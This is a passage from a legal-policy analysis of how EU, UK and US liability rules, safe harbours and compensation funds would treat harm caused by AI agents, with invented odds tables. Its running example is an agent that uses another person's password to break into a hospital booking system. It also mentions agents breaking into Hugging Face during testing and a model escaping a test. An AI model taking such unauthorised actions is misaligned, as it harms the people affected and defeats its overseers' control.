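The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but proof that it was careful is not enough, because the court must decide whether the agent was as safe as people had a right to expect, and a carefully tested agent may not have been. In a negligence case, the developer would show the court its 10,000 forged requests and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, but under the directive a complete log of the accident would be more useful. A log showing that a hospital technician shut down the booking system by mistake would rebut the presumption of causation, however good or bad the testing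 was.

Test records still help when they show how the product behaves. For example, results from the released version might support an argument that the agent could not have sent a particular command. An old report on a different version would be much weaker evidence. The developer may need such evidence long after the release, because a claimant generally has up to ten years to bring a claim. She must also bring it within three years of when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

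### Article 11: defences, including the state of knowledge

Even if the claimant establishes a defect and causation, the developer is not liable if it proves one of the defences in Article 11, several of which have unusual effects for AI.

The developer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If a model causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, an injured individual might therefore have no claim under the directive. A company that first used the model commercially in its own European business would probably have put it into service, so the defence would mainly protect developers whose models are still being tested or are used elsewhere.

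A manufacturer can also argue that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence where the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can still supply updates. Nearly every model that a developer hosts itself meets this condition.

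To use legal compliance as a defence, the developer must prove that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. A certificate showing that the agent met every applicable rule would not be enough.

A developer that supplies its model as a component of another company's product is not liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or from the other company's instructions. The customer documents that Barrett and colleagues recommend would be useful evidence in such a case. If the customer had ignored a warning about the filter and connected the agent to a shared inbox, the developer could argue that the defect came from the customer's design.

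The state-of-knowledge defence requires the most scientific evidence. The developer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it released the product or while the product was under its control. The developer's own ignorance does not count, so a company cannot skip the research and then rely on not having known.

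In the hospital case, this defence looks weak, because a tester who tried one borrowed password could have found the fault in the filter. The outside security firm's month of failed attacks would show only that one firm had missed it. The defence would suit a kind of failure that researchers could not yet detect, and a safety case with dated reviews of the research could help to prove this. But a developer that keeps control of the model would also have to follow the research after release, because a later discovery could end the defence.

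Member states can depart from this defence under certain conditions. Jones Day reports that Finland's draft leaves it out, while Germany and Sweden want to keep it because they think it makes insurance prices more predictable and protects incentives to innovate. A developer could therefore be held liable in Finland but not in Germany on the same evidence.

Other parts of the directive close some common exits. A contract cannot limit what the developer owes the injured person. Nor can the developer pay less because a third party contributed to the damage, so the hospital employee who once emailed the password would not reduce the patient's compensation. (Companies liable for the same damage can settle their shares among themselves afterwards.)

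### How much of this is in force?

A directive requires member states to change their laws, but a claimant generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company, so the patient's new rights depend on where she sues. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states, including Poland and Lithuania, had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany had taken significant steps by late October. In early December, Ireland's government still expected to meet the deadline, according to Matheson, but had not published a draft law. Under the Windsor Framework, Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, but it had reported no significant progress by September.

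Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, and DLA Piper expects both sets of rules to apply in parallel for about ten years. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, so AI models may move to them sooner than most products.

No court has yet been able to decide a case about a product that came onto the market after the cut-off, so there is no direct evidence of how developers will respond. At least one law firm, Matheson, has noticed the incentive and advises medical companies to review how they store evidence about safety, performance and decisions so that they can retrieve it in a lawsuit. This advice doesn't show that any company has run extra tests.

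The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might also have helped the hospital group. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider debate about over-regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Claims based on fault still depend on national law.

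### England and Wales: accept the defect or fight it

The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, proposes to treat software and AI systems as products and to help claimants who face exceptional difficulties with evidence. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) lists criteria these claimants would have to meet, including an arguable case and facts that are not fanciful.

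Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) says the developer could then either accept the alleged defect or contest it. If it accepted, damages would start at 50% of the full amount and the court could adjust them. If it contested, it would have to rebut a presumption. Legal 500 describes the presumption as a separate, more limited measure for cases where the defendant has much better information than the claimant and it would be fair to put the burden on the defendant. The two accounts agree on the 50% option, which has no equivalent in the EU directive.

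The proposals don't include a presumption of causation, though the Commission invites views on one. The patient would still have to prove that the break-in led to her injury. The existing defences would remain, including the one for undiscoverable defects.

The Commission also proposes seven principles for judging whether a product is defective, which could affect safety claims more directly. Breach of any one would be enough. One concerns warnings or information that fail to convey a risk accurately and clearly, or that play it down, so a developer with a misleading system card might breach it. Another concerns risks that the producer could reasonably have reduced without spoiling the product's benefits, so a developer that ignored a cheap repair might breach it. Mondaq doubts that these principles could operate without undermining the existing, more open test.

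The Law Commission's list of main proposals contains no new duty of disclosure. The project's terms of reference mentioned the EU's disclosure rules, according to CMS's *Product liability reform*, but English courts already order parties to disclose documents in ordinary lawsuits. The proposals are not law. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, the Commission expects to make its recommendations late that year, and the government does not have to accept them.

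### Full reversal

A full reversal puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start, so the claimant does not first have to establish a presumption. A well-known model in British criminal law is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers, and other people whom their work may endanger, so far as is reasonably practicable. When the alleged offence is failing to do what was practicable or reasonably practicable, section 40 requires the accused to prove that they could not have done more by that standard. The prosecution still has to show that the duty applied and that the accused failed to ensure safety.

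Section 40 does not govern claims for compensation, so a legislature would have to write a similar rule for AI. Haykel's proposed presumption for AI agents closely resembles such a rule. If the burden of proof were fully reversed, the hospital group would have to prove that the agent entered its system and caused the loss, and the developer would have to prove that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

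Suppose a developer without records loses 90% of such cases. With good records it loses 20%, as it did under negligence, because a court that can see what the developer did has less need to rely on the burden of proof. Good records therefore cut the developer's expected bill from $18 million to $4 million, a saving of $14 million.

The result depends on what the records contain, so the table varies the chance that a developer with records loses. It keeps the chance that a developer without records loses fixed at 10% under negligence and 90% under reversal.

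| Chance of losing with records | Value of records under negligence | Value of records under reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$1 million | +$17 million |
| 20% | −$2 million | +$14 million |
| 50% | −$8 million | +$8 million |
| 95% | −$17 million | −$1 million |

Reversing the burden of proof adds $16 million to the value of the records in every row. This increase depends only on how much worse the developer does without records when the burden moves, which here is 80% of $20 million. In the last row, the records are so damaging that the developer is still better off without them, but by only $1 million instead of $17 million.

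Before an accident, a developer would multiply these sums by the chance that it happens. At 1 in 100, the $14 million saving is worth $140,000. The cheapest outside audit costs $300,000, so it would save the developer more than it costs only if it helped with at least three risks of this size. Keeping internal records might cost far less.

Reversing the burden of proof has a weaker effect if a court lets engineers testify from memory in place of missing records. If a developer without records loses only half the time, keeping records saves it $6 million. The effect is also weaker if judges expect too much. If even a developer with excellent records loses 80% of the time, keeping them saves it only $2 million, and it may decide that gathering proof is not worth the trouble. Reversal works best when courts accept good evidence and reject poor evidence, which requires judges or experts who can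 tell the difference.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how the EU's presumption for excessive difficulty would affect developers if a legislature extended it to businesses. Suppose a developer without records loses 90% of the time when the court grants the presumption and 10% of the time when it does not. Records that leave the developer with a 20% chance of losing would improve its odds if courts granted the presumption in more than one case in eight. Courts could therefore change a developer's incentives by using the rule fairly infrequently, as long as they used it predictably.

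The Law Commission's 50% option would weaken the incentive to keep records. On a claim of the same size, with no dispute about causation, a developer without records could accept the defect and pay $10 million rather than contest it and expect to pay $18 million. A developer with records would contest the defect and expect to pay $4 million. Records would save it $6 million, compared with $14 million under a full reversal. The option might still be worthwhile, because claimants would get some money without a long technical dispute.

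A fair objection to full reversal is that some careful developers cannot prove their care, perhaps because no reliable test exists for the failure in question, and would pay as if they had been negligent. Their competitors might learn to produce impressive documents without making anything safer, which Feakins and colleagues criticise as "paper safety". The calculation measures only what persuades a court, so it cannot show whether a developer has improved safety or only its documents.

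### Strict liability with no defence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would classify developing, training and releasing frontier AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, defect or compliance with industry practice. The bill contains no defence for a developer with a good safety case, and it specifically bars developers from arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

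The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run above a set number of calculations, provisionally 10²⁶, and that maintain or control a frontier model. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital group's $20 million is far below the property damage threshold, so it could sue under the bill only if a court decided that two days without one group's booking system was a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Otherwise it would have to sue for negligence, which the bill still allows.

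Above the thresholds, records would still matter for proving that the model caused the harm. They would also matter if several developers had contributed to one model. Each would owe the victims the whole amount, but a developer that paid could recover a share from the others based on how much each contributed to the harm. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it themselves, would instead be liable for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of the release. A tester's written warning could then be used as evidence against the company.

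The Future of Life Institute argues that careful work cannot eliminate the risk, and that the few companies that profit from it should bear the cost. The bill also protects smaller businesses, because unaffiliated deployers would not be liable under it and developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to them. This approach makes sense if victims of a disaster would otherwise spend years arguing about whose tests were adequate. But the bill does not require insurance, so it does nothing about developers that lack the assets to pay damages.

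A developer would still have a strong reason to prevent a disaster it could afford to pay for. But evidence of care would not affect the verdict, so a developer with a thorough safety case would owe the victims as much as one with no safety documentation.

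## Can documentation earn a developer protection from lawsuits?

A safe harbour limits liability for companies that meet stated conditions, so it would let a developer with a thorough safety case use that work to its advantage in court. In the versions proposed for AI, the developer publishes evidence about its system or allows inspections, and in return the law makes the developer harder to sue. This could solve the problem that keeping records can make a developer more likely to lose a lawsuit.

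When documentation protects a developer from lawsuits, some injured people can no longer recover their losses. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much protection the law gives and how much the evidence proves.

### Four strengths of protection

| Protection | What the developer must do | What an injured person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Meet the condition, for example by holding a certificate | Sue only if an exception applies |
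| Affirmative defence | Raise the defence and prove that it met the condition | Dispute that it met the condition |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Prove that it met the condition | Produce evidence that it was careless anyway |
| Admissible evidence with no fixed weight | Show the court its documents | Argue that the documents prove little |

An affirmative defence can be almost the same as immunity in practice if the developer only has to prove that it holds a certificate. It can do that with a single page, and the quality of its testing never comes up.

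A presumption of reasonable care may do less than its name suggests. The claimant in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless, so the presumption changes the result only if it leads the court to demand stronger evidence than usual. (The EU's presumptions work the other way, in the claimant's favour.)

### Dean Ball's licensed certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers strong protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose a body, apply for certification and accept a yearly audit. Nobody could then bring a tort claim against the developer for harm caused by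 other people's misuse of its models.

Suppose a criminal tells the agent in the hospital example to break into the booking system. The hospital group could sue the criminal but not a certified developer, even if the developer's ordinary carelessness had made the attack possible. The developer would lose this protection only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

In the original accident, however, nobody told the agent to use another person's password. The group could probably still sue, since the protection covers only misuse. But the developer might argue that the customer misused the agent by connecting it to an inbox that contained passwords. Courts would often have to decide whether an agent had failed or a customer had misused it.

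Ball also leaves developers liable for harm from their own use of a model. If a model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers, the victims can sue the developer. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as this kind of harm. Developers would also keep their ordinary corporate liability, such as for accidents at work, and their duties under civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

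Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, although people can sue a power company whose badly maintained line starts a fire. Tort liability usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and Ball thinks this test doesn't usefully limit liability for a technology that can help with almost anything people do. He also expects claimants to pursue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, he writes, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however small its part.

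The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company carries whatever its customers say, while an AI developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can monitor how people use it. Ball himself points out that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his proposal, a developer that disliked the standards could decline certification and remain open to lawsuits.

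Ball offers two weaker versions of the safe harbour. One would limit it to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. Somebody would have to estimate the damage before any trial, so he suggests that the statute name a neutral party to do it.

This version would keep lawsuits over disasters that cost more than the developer owns, where lawsuits are least effective. It would remove the $20 million claims that a large developer could afford to pay and would therefore try to avoid.

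The other version would replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims. It would give developers weaker protection but cover more cases, including those where the agent went wrong by itself. Ball expects some developers would not think this version worth joining.

### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, a bill written by state senator Jerry McNerney, but ended up with a much weaker one. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there.

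| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | None |
| September 2026, as signed | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

The March 2025 draft went further than Ball's proposal. It covered accidents as well as misuse, and it protected businesses that used a certified system as well as the developer. Only intentional misconduct defeated the defence. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the draft, the pedestrian's family could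 not have sued the company or the developer.

At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption. The new wording protected only developers. It presumed only that they had taken care, so it would probably not have helped them against a strict liability claim. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Evidence that the developer had ignored an engineer's warning might have been enough.

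The bill then stalled when the committee held it on 23 May (Plural Policy, 2025). It came back in January 2026 without the presumption (successive drafts in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The Senate's summary of the new version gives no reason for the change (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Consumer lawyers and child advocates had objected to the legal protection, so removing it may have made the bill easier to pass. The change did not win over the technology companies, whose trade association TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives.

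A July 2026 amendment to California's SB 813 added a milder clause about lawsuits. It was one of several amendments made in response to feedback, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators later dropped a planned AI safety commission and a higher tier of standards for systems that exceeded the legal minimum. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

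Under the final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law doesn't require developers to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

This clause probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The clause makes it harder for a claimant to argue that the court should ignore an audit, but it doesn't let a developer argue that the audit settles the matter. Either side can use the clause, so the hospital group could rely on an audit that had found a fault in the filter.

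The July draft also referred to an audit "performed on the system or model" that caused the harm, but the final law omits those words. A developer might therefore offer an audit of an earlier version, and the judge or jury would have to notice and give it less weight.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The clause about lawsuits cannot apply until the agency identifies some standards.

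### Narrower exchanges in Congress, Texas and Utah

Other American proposals and laws protect a smaller group of companies or apply to fewer claims.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would give developers immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI product to serve a client and the product makes a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date a model card, which describes how the model performs and where it fails, and a specification of how it should behave. The developer would lose the immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill is based on the assumption that a professional who knows a tool's limits can check its work. This makes more sense for a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis than for the hospital group, which did not know that the agent was in its system.

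The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violations. A company can qualify if it finds the problem through adversarial testing, for example, or through an internal review. For the review to count, the company must also substantially comply with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST, and not just have it on file. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence protects a company from state penalties but doesn't stop a victim from suing for negligence.

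Utah passed a law in 2025 for chatbots that offer mental health support. It gives suppliers an affirmative defence against certain claims if they write a safety policy, file it with the state's consumer protection division and keep records of how they developed the chatbot. The supplier must also have been following the policy when the alleged violation happened, so it needs evidence of what it actually did. But the supplier writes the policy itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as the law allows.

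### The case for the exchange

Supporters of a safe harbour want developers to know what the law expects before an accident. Ball argues that if courts set the standard, the first rules for frontier AI will come from judges and juries with no particular expertise, and will depend on which accidents happen to reach trial. A certifier could publish its requirements in advance and update them as the technology changes.

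Certifiers might also learn things that neither a court nor a single developer would, because they would examine several companies every year, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Developers that share safety information directly with each other risk breaking competition law, and Ball suggests that a certifier could act as a go-between.

Ball's argument about compensation is weaker. Only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But that programme pays victims from a fund, and Ball's proposal has none, so a victim of misuse whose attacker had no money would get nothing.

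### Weak certifiers, old standards and unpaid victims

Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee worried about this in the 2025 draft of SB 813. The draft also let certifiers audit their own independence, gave the attorney general no clear way to monitor them, and made loss of status the worst penalty for a bad certifier.

Ball would discourage lenient certification by making it risky for developers. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, every developer that certifier had approved would immediately lose protection from lawsuits, so a careful company would avoid a certifier known to be lax. This might work, but it also gives the government a reason to hesitate, because revoking one licence could expose several innocent companies to lawsuits. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious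 misconduct.

Revocation can also come too late to help the victim. Under the 2025 draft, a developer could rely on a certificate that was valid when the injury happened, so a person whose injury revealed that the certifier was incompetent would still have faced the developer's defence.

The final California law partly addresses this problem. An approved auditor may charge a normal market fee to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The company can still choose a different auditor the next year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired may be reluctant to write a critical report.

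Another objection is that certification could lock in safety standards too early. Once a developer has its certificate, it has less financial reason to look for dangers the standard doesn't cover. Even the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which supported the 2025 bill's voluntary approach, warned against deciding too soon what the rules should require and who should judge compliance. Ball hopes competition between certifiers will keep standards current. But he notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, so an annual audit could be dozens of updates out of date when an accident happens. The 2025 draft tried to address this by making certifiers specify which changes would require a new certificate.

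The Consumer Attorneys of California raise the most difficult objection to a strong liability shield. They argue that a developer can already cite its compliance with good standards to persuade a court that it took care, and that injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards are poor. The best reply is that a developer may not pay for an expensive audit if it cannot predict how a court will treat the results. This is a reason to give good audits some predictable weight, but not to make them decisive.

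### What investors and developers want

Venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, opposes giving developers legal protection in exchange for documentation. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* argues that audits and certificates are weak proxies for preventing harm, and that they burden startups more than large companies. The cost argument has some force, since even the cheapest outside audit is expensive.

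In place of certification, a16z wants courts to presume that the user is liable for what an AI system produces in response to a prompt, unless the developer is clearly responsible. It also favours caps on damages and a deadline for lawsuits that runs from the product's release. These rules would protect developers from lawsuits without requiring them to test or document anything, so they would not encourage developers to produce evidence. The presumption also suits chatbots better than agents, because an agent can do things its user didn't request, and the user in the hospital example never asked for anyone's password.

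One of the firm's ideas would produce more evidence about model failures. The law would protect a developer from liability for promptly reporting a failure to a federal agency, as American law already does for some reports of cyberattacks. The developer could then warn others about a fault without giving claimants an admission to use in court. Victims could still sue over the harm itself, as long as the law protected only the report and not the underlying facts.

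Trade associations opposed SB 813 even when it offered legal protection. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet wanted the state to use established international standards bodies. Some leading developers have accepted audits without legal protection in return. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported an Illinois bill that required annual audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

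### Which protection rewards good evidence?

A developer can benefit from having any documents at all, or from having documents that show its system is safe. We can separate these two benefits using the hospital group's $20 million claim. If we assume that a developer with no documents loses 60% of such cases, it expects to pay $12 million. The other odds in the table are also invented, on the assumption that the certifier accepts any tidy set of documents.

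| Rule | Chance of losing with tidy but empty documents | Chance of losing with good evidence | Saving from empty documents | Extra saving from good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, or a defence that needs only a certificate | 0% | 0% | $12 million | $0 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 45% | 10% | $3 million | $7 million |
| Admissible evidence with no fixed weight | 55% | 20% | $1 million | $7 million |

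Immunity saves the developer the most but gives it no reason to do more than keep its paperwork in order. Under the two weaker rules, most of the saving comes from the quality of the evidence, because the claimant can challenge a poor audit in court.

The weaker rules also preserve much of the incentive to have an audit. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 100, good evidence is worth $120,000 to the developer under immunity, $100,000 under the presumption and $80,000 as ordinary evidence. A $300,000 audit would pay for itself if it provided good evidence on three such risks under immunity or the presumption, or on four if it counted only as ordinary evidence.

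If a certifier rejected every empty file, only developers with good evidence would get the $12 million saving from immunity, and immunity would reward good evidence more than any other rule. With these numbers, the certifier would have to reject about 58% of empty files for immunity to reward good evidence as much as the presumption does. Nobody can know in advance whether a new certifier will be that strict.

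An affirmative defence can also reward good evidence if the developer has to prove more than that it holds a certificate. Utah's defence is a modest example, since it requires the supplier to have been following its policy. A legislature could go further and require proof that the tested version was the one that caused the harm and that the developer had fixed the faults its tests revealed.

The presumption works well only if the claimant can see the developer's files. Suppose the hospital group gets the certificate but not the test results behind it. The group could not show that the documents are empty, and a developer with empty documents might see its chance of losing fall from 45% to 15%. Empty documents would then save the developer $9 million, and good evidence would save only $1 million more. A legislature could prevent this by letting a developer rely on an audit in court only if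 it gives the other side the full report, the test results and the auditor's unresolved objections.

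## How can victims be paid first and the money recovered afterwards?

A dispute over whether an audit was adequate can take years, and under the rules described so far the injured person has to wait for the outcome. Under a pay-then-recover scheme, someone pays the victim soon after the harm, and parties that are better able to wait argue later about who should bear the cost.

In the hospital example, an insurer or a public fund would pay the group its $20 million once the group had shown how much it lost and that the agent caused the loss. The payer would then bring a recovery claim against the developer. The safety case and the test results would matter only in the recovery claim, because the amount the group lost during two days without a booking system does not depend on whether the developer was careful.

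Alternatively, the developer could pay the group itself and then try to reclaim the money from a fund, or from another company that it blames, such as the customer that connected the agent to an inbox full of passwords. Whoever wants the money back has to start the proceedings and usually has to prove its case. A developer without records can wait while an insurer struggles to prove carelessness, but if that developer has already paid out $20 million, it has to produce evidence to get any of it back.

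### Self-driving cars in Britain

The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer pay first. If an insured car on the government's list of self-driving vehicles causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for deaths and injuries, and for property damage up to a limit. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the aim is to spare people a long and costly claim against the manufacturer.

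The insurer can start a recovery claim once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what it owes the victim. Anyone else who was liable to the victim then has the same liability to the insurer. Under a schedule to the UK Parliament's Act, the insurer has two years from that point to sue in Scotland. The insurer must give the victim anything it recovers beyond what it had agreed or been ordered to pay.

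Because the liability is the same, the insurer must prove whatever the victim would have had to prove, including the manufacturer's negligence if the claim depends on it. The Act moves the task of finding evidence from an injured pedestrian to a company with lawyers, engineers and perhaps dozens of similar claims. That is a real improvement, but a manufacturer that kept few records still has an advantage.

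The Act also protects the victim's rights from the car owner's mistakes. An insurer can refuse to cover an owner's own injuries if he altered the software against the terms of the policy or failed to install an update he should have known was critical to safety. The insurer still pays an injured pedestrian, and can then reclaim the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. A similar rule for AI agents would compensate the patient even if the customer had loosened the agent's filter, and the insurer and the customer would settle any dispute about the setting between themselves.

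The insurer's duty to pay came into force on 21 April 2021, according to the updated text of the UK Parliament's Act. The Act requires the government to report on whether self-driving vehicles have appropriate insurance, but not on how often insurers recover money from manufacturers. The report may therefore contain little evidence of whether recovery claims change what manufacturers test or record.

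The British scheme relies on compulsory motor insurance, so almost every accident has a payer. AI agents generally have no such insurance. The hospital group might have its own cover for lost business, but if it didn't, a legislature would have to create a payer before copying the rest of the scheme.

### Oil spills in America

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, victims normally claim from the polluter first, and a public fund can pay if that fails. Suppose an oil spill ruins a fisherman's season. Under the claims procedure in the U.S. Code, he normally presents his claim to the responsible party, such as the ship's owner, or to the company that guarantees its debts. If they all deny liability, or if nobody settles within 90 days, he can either sue or ask the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to pay, but he can't do both at once. He can also claim for his short-term losses before he knows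 the full amount, and he can still claim the rest after accepting that money.

When the government learns of a spill, it identifies the source if it can and notifies the company, which has five days to deny being the source. Within 15 days of being named as the source, a company that doesn't deny it must begin advertising how to claim. If the source is unknown, the government tells people how to claim from the Fund.

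Once the Fund has paid, the United States takes over the claimant's rights against the polluter, as the Department of Justice (2015) explained to the Supreme Court. Under the U.S. Code's provision on subrogation, the Attorney General can then sue for the compensation, plus interest, administrative costs and lawyers' fees. This should discourage polluters from ignoring claims in the hope that the government will pay.

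The Act also makes some companies pay first and recover the money afterwards. A shipowner that blames a spill entirely on somebody else must still pay the claimants, according to the text on OpenJurist. It can then seek the money from the other party or the Fund. To recover from the Fund, the shipowner must show either that it had a defence or that the Act limits its liability, according to FindLaw's copy of the law. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, lists only three defences: an act of God, an act of war, and the sole negligence of a third party that had no contract with the company. It says that proving one is "by no means a simple task".

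Making AI developers pay first would probably produce more evidence, because a developer with missing records would lose its refund. But being careful is not a defence in oil law, so if a legislature copied that law's defences for AI, a developer with an excellent safety case could still get nothing back. An AI version would have to refund developers that prove they took reasonable care, and somebody would have to finance the refunds.

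### How much the payer gets back

America's experience with oil spills suggests that a fund should not count on recovering most of what it spends. *U.S. Coast Guard National Pollution Funds Center* (2015), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the Fund's accounts for fiscal years 2011 to 2013. Excluding Deepwater Horizon, the Fund spent more than $360 million on damage claims and oil removal. It billed polluters for $272 million and collected $39 million, less than 11 cents for every dollar it spent.

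The auditors found several reasons why the Fund had not billed polluters for many of its larger payments. Sometimes the polluter had already reached the legal limit on its liability. In other cases the Fund could not establish every element of liability, or nobody knew where the oil had come from. Better records might have helped the Fund establish liability or trace the oil, but would not have helped where the polluter had reached the limit.

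These figures make recovery look somewhat worse than it is. The Fund often deals with spills for which no polluter has paid, so its accounts leave out many of the claims companies settled themselves. The Fund may also have collected on some bills after the period ended.

The Superfund programme, which cleans up hazardous waste sites, had a similar record in its early years. In 1994, GAO reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had reached agreements to recover only $1.2 billion of the $8.7 billion it had spent on the programme. The agency did much better at making polluters clean up sites themselves. GAO later reported that the agency's enforcement had secured an estimated $29.9 billion by 2007, mostly in commitments from polluters to do the cleanup work.

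Money is hard to get back once the public has spent it, which is a reason to have the developer pay first. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agency probably had to clean up the sites whose polluters were missing or bankrupt. Still, a scheme for AI could sensibly give the developer a short time to pay, as the oil law does, and use the fund only when the developer refuses or can't.

### What the EU directive allows

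The European Union's new product liability directive helps those who have already paid for a victim's losses, though it doesn't order anyone to pay in advance. Under Article 5(2), someone who has taken over an injured person's rights, by law or by contract, can bring her claim. If a health insurer has paid for the patient's treatment and national law gives it her rights, it could pursue the developer. As the claimant, it could presumably ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence, and use the directive's presumptions of defect and causation. The hospital group's insurer could not recover the $20 million this way, because companies have no claim under the directive for an insurer to take over.

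Article 14 concerns companies that share liability for the same damage. Suppose a manufacturer builds a developer's model into a home-care robot, the model fails, and the robot injures someone. If the manufacturer compensates the victim, it can try to recover the money from the developer under national law, so what it must prove could vary from country to country. Article 12 removes this right if the developer was a small company when it put the software on the market and the manufacturer had agreed by contract not to seek recovery from it.

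Article 8(5) is for victims who get nothing because no company is liable, or because the liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist. Member states may, but don't have to, use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, preferably without public revenue. A scheme under this article would pay only after the ordinary route to compensation had failed, so the patient would still have to wait.

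### The hospital group's $20 million

Suppose a fund pays the hospital group the full $20 million and then claims against the developer. We can apply the invented odds from the earlier discussion of the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that it took care, the fund wins 20% of the time against a developer with good records and 90% of the time against one without records. If the fund has to prove carelessness, it still wins 20% of the time against the developer with good records, but only 10% of the time against the one without.

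| Who has the burden of proof in the recovery claim | Developer's records | Fund expects to recover | Gap that someone must fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Good | $4 million | $16 million |
| Developer | None | $18 million | $2 million |
| Fund | Good | $4 million | $16 million |
| Fund | None | $2 million | $18 million |

The group receives $20 million in every row, but paying it early doesn't change the developer's incentive to keep records. If the fund has to prove carelessness, the developer still saves $2 million by having no records, just as it did when the group was suing it. A legislature that wants evidence as well as quick compensation must also shift the burden of proof in the recovery claim to the developer.

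When developers have the burden of proof, the more often they can prove that they were careful, the less the fund recovers from them and the more money it needs from other sources.

### Levies on developers

One answer is to make all developers contribute to the fund. If 100 developers each have a 1 in 100 chance every year of causing an accident like the one at the hospital, the fund pays out $20 million in an average year. If every developer keeps good records, the fund recovers $4 million and has to charge each developer a levy of $160,000. If none keeps records, it recovers $18 million and the levy is only $20,000 each. In both cases, the developers together pay the whole $20 million.

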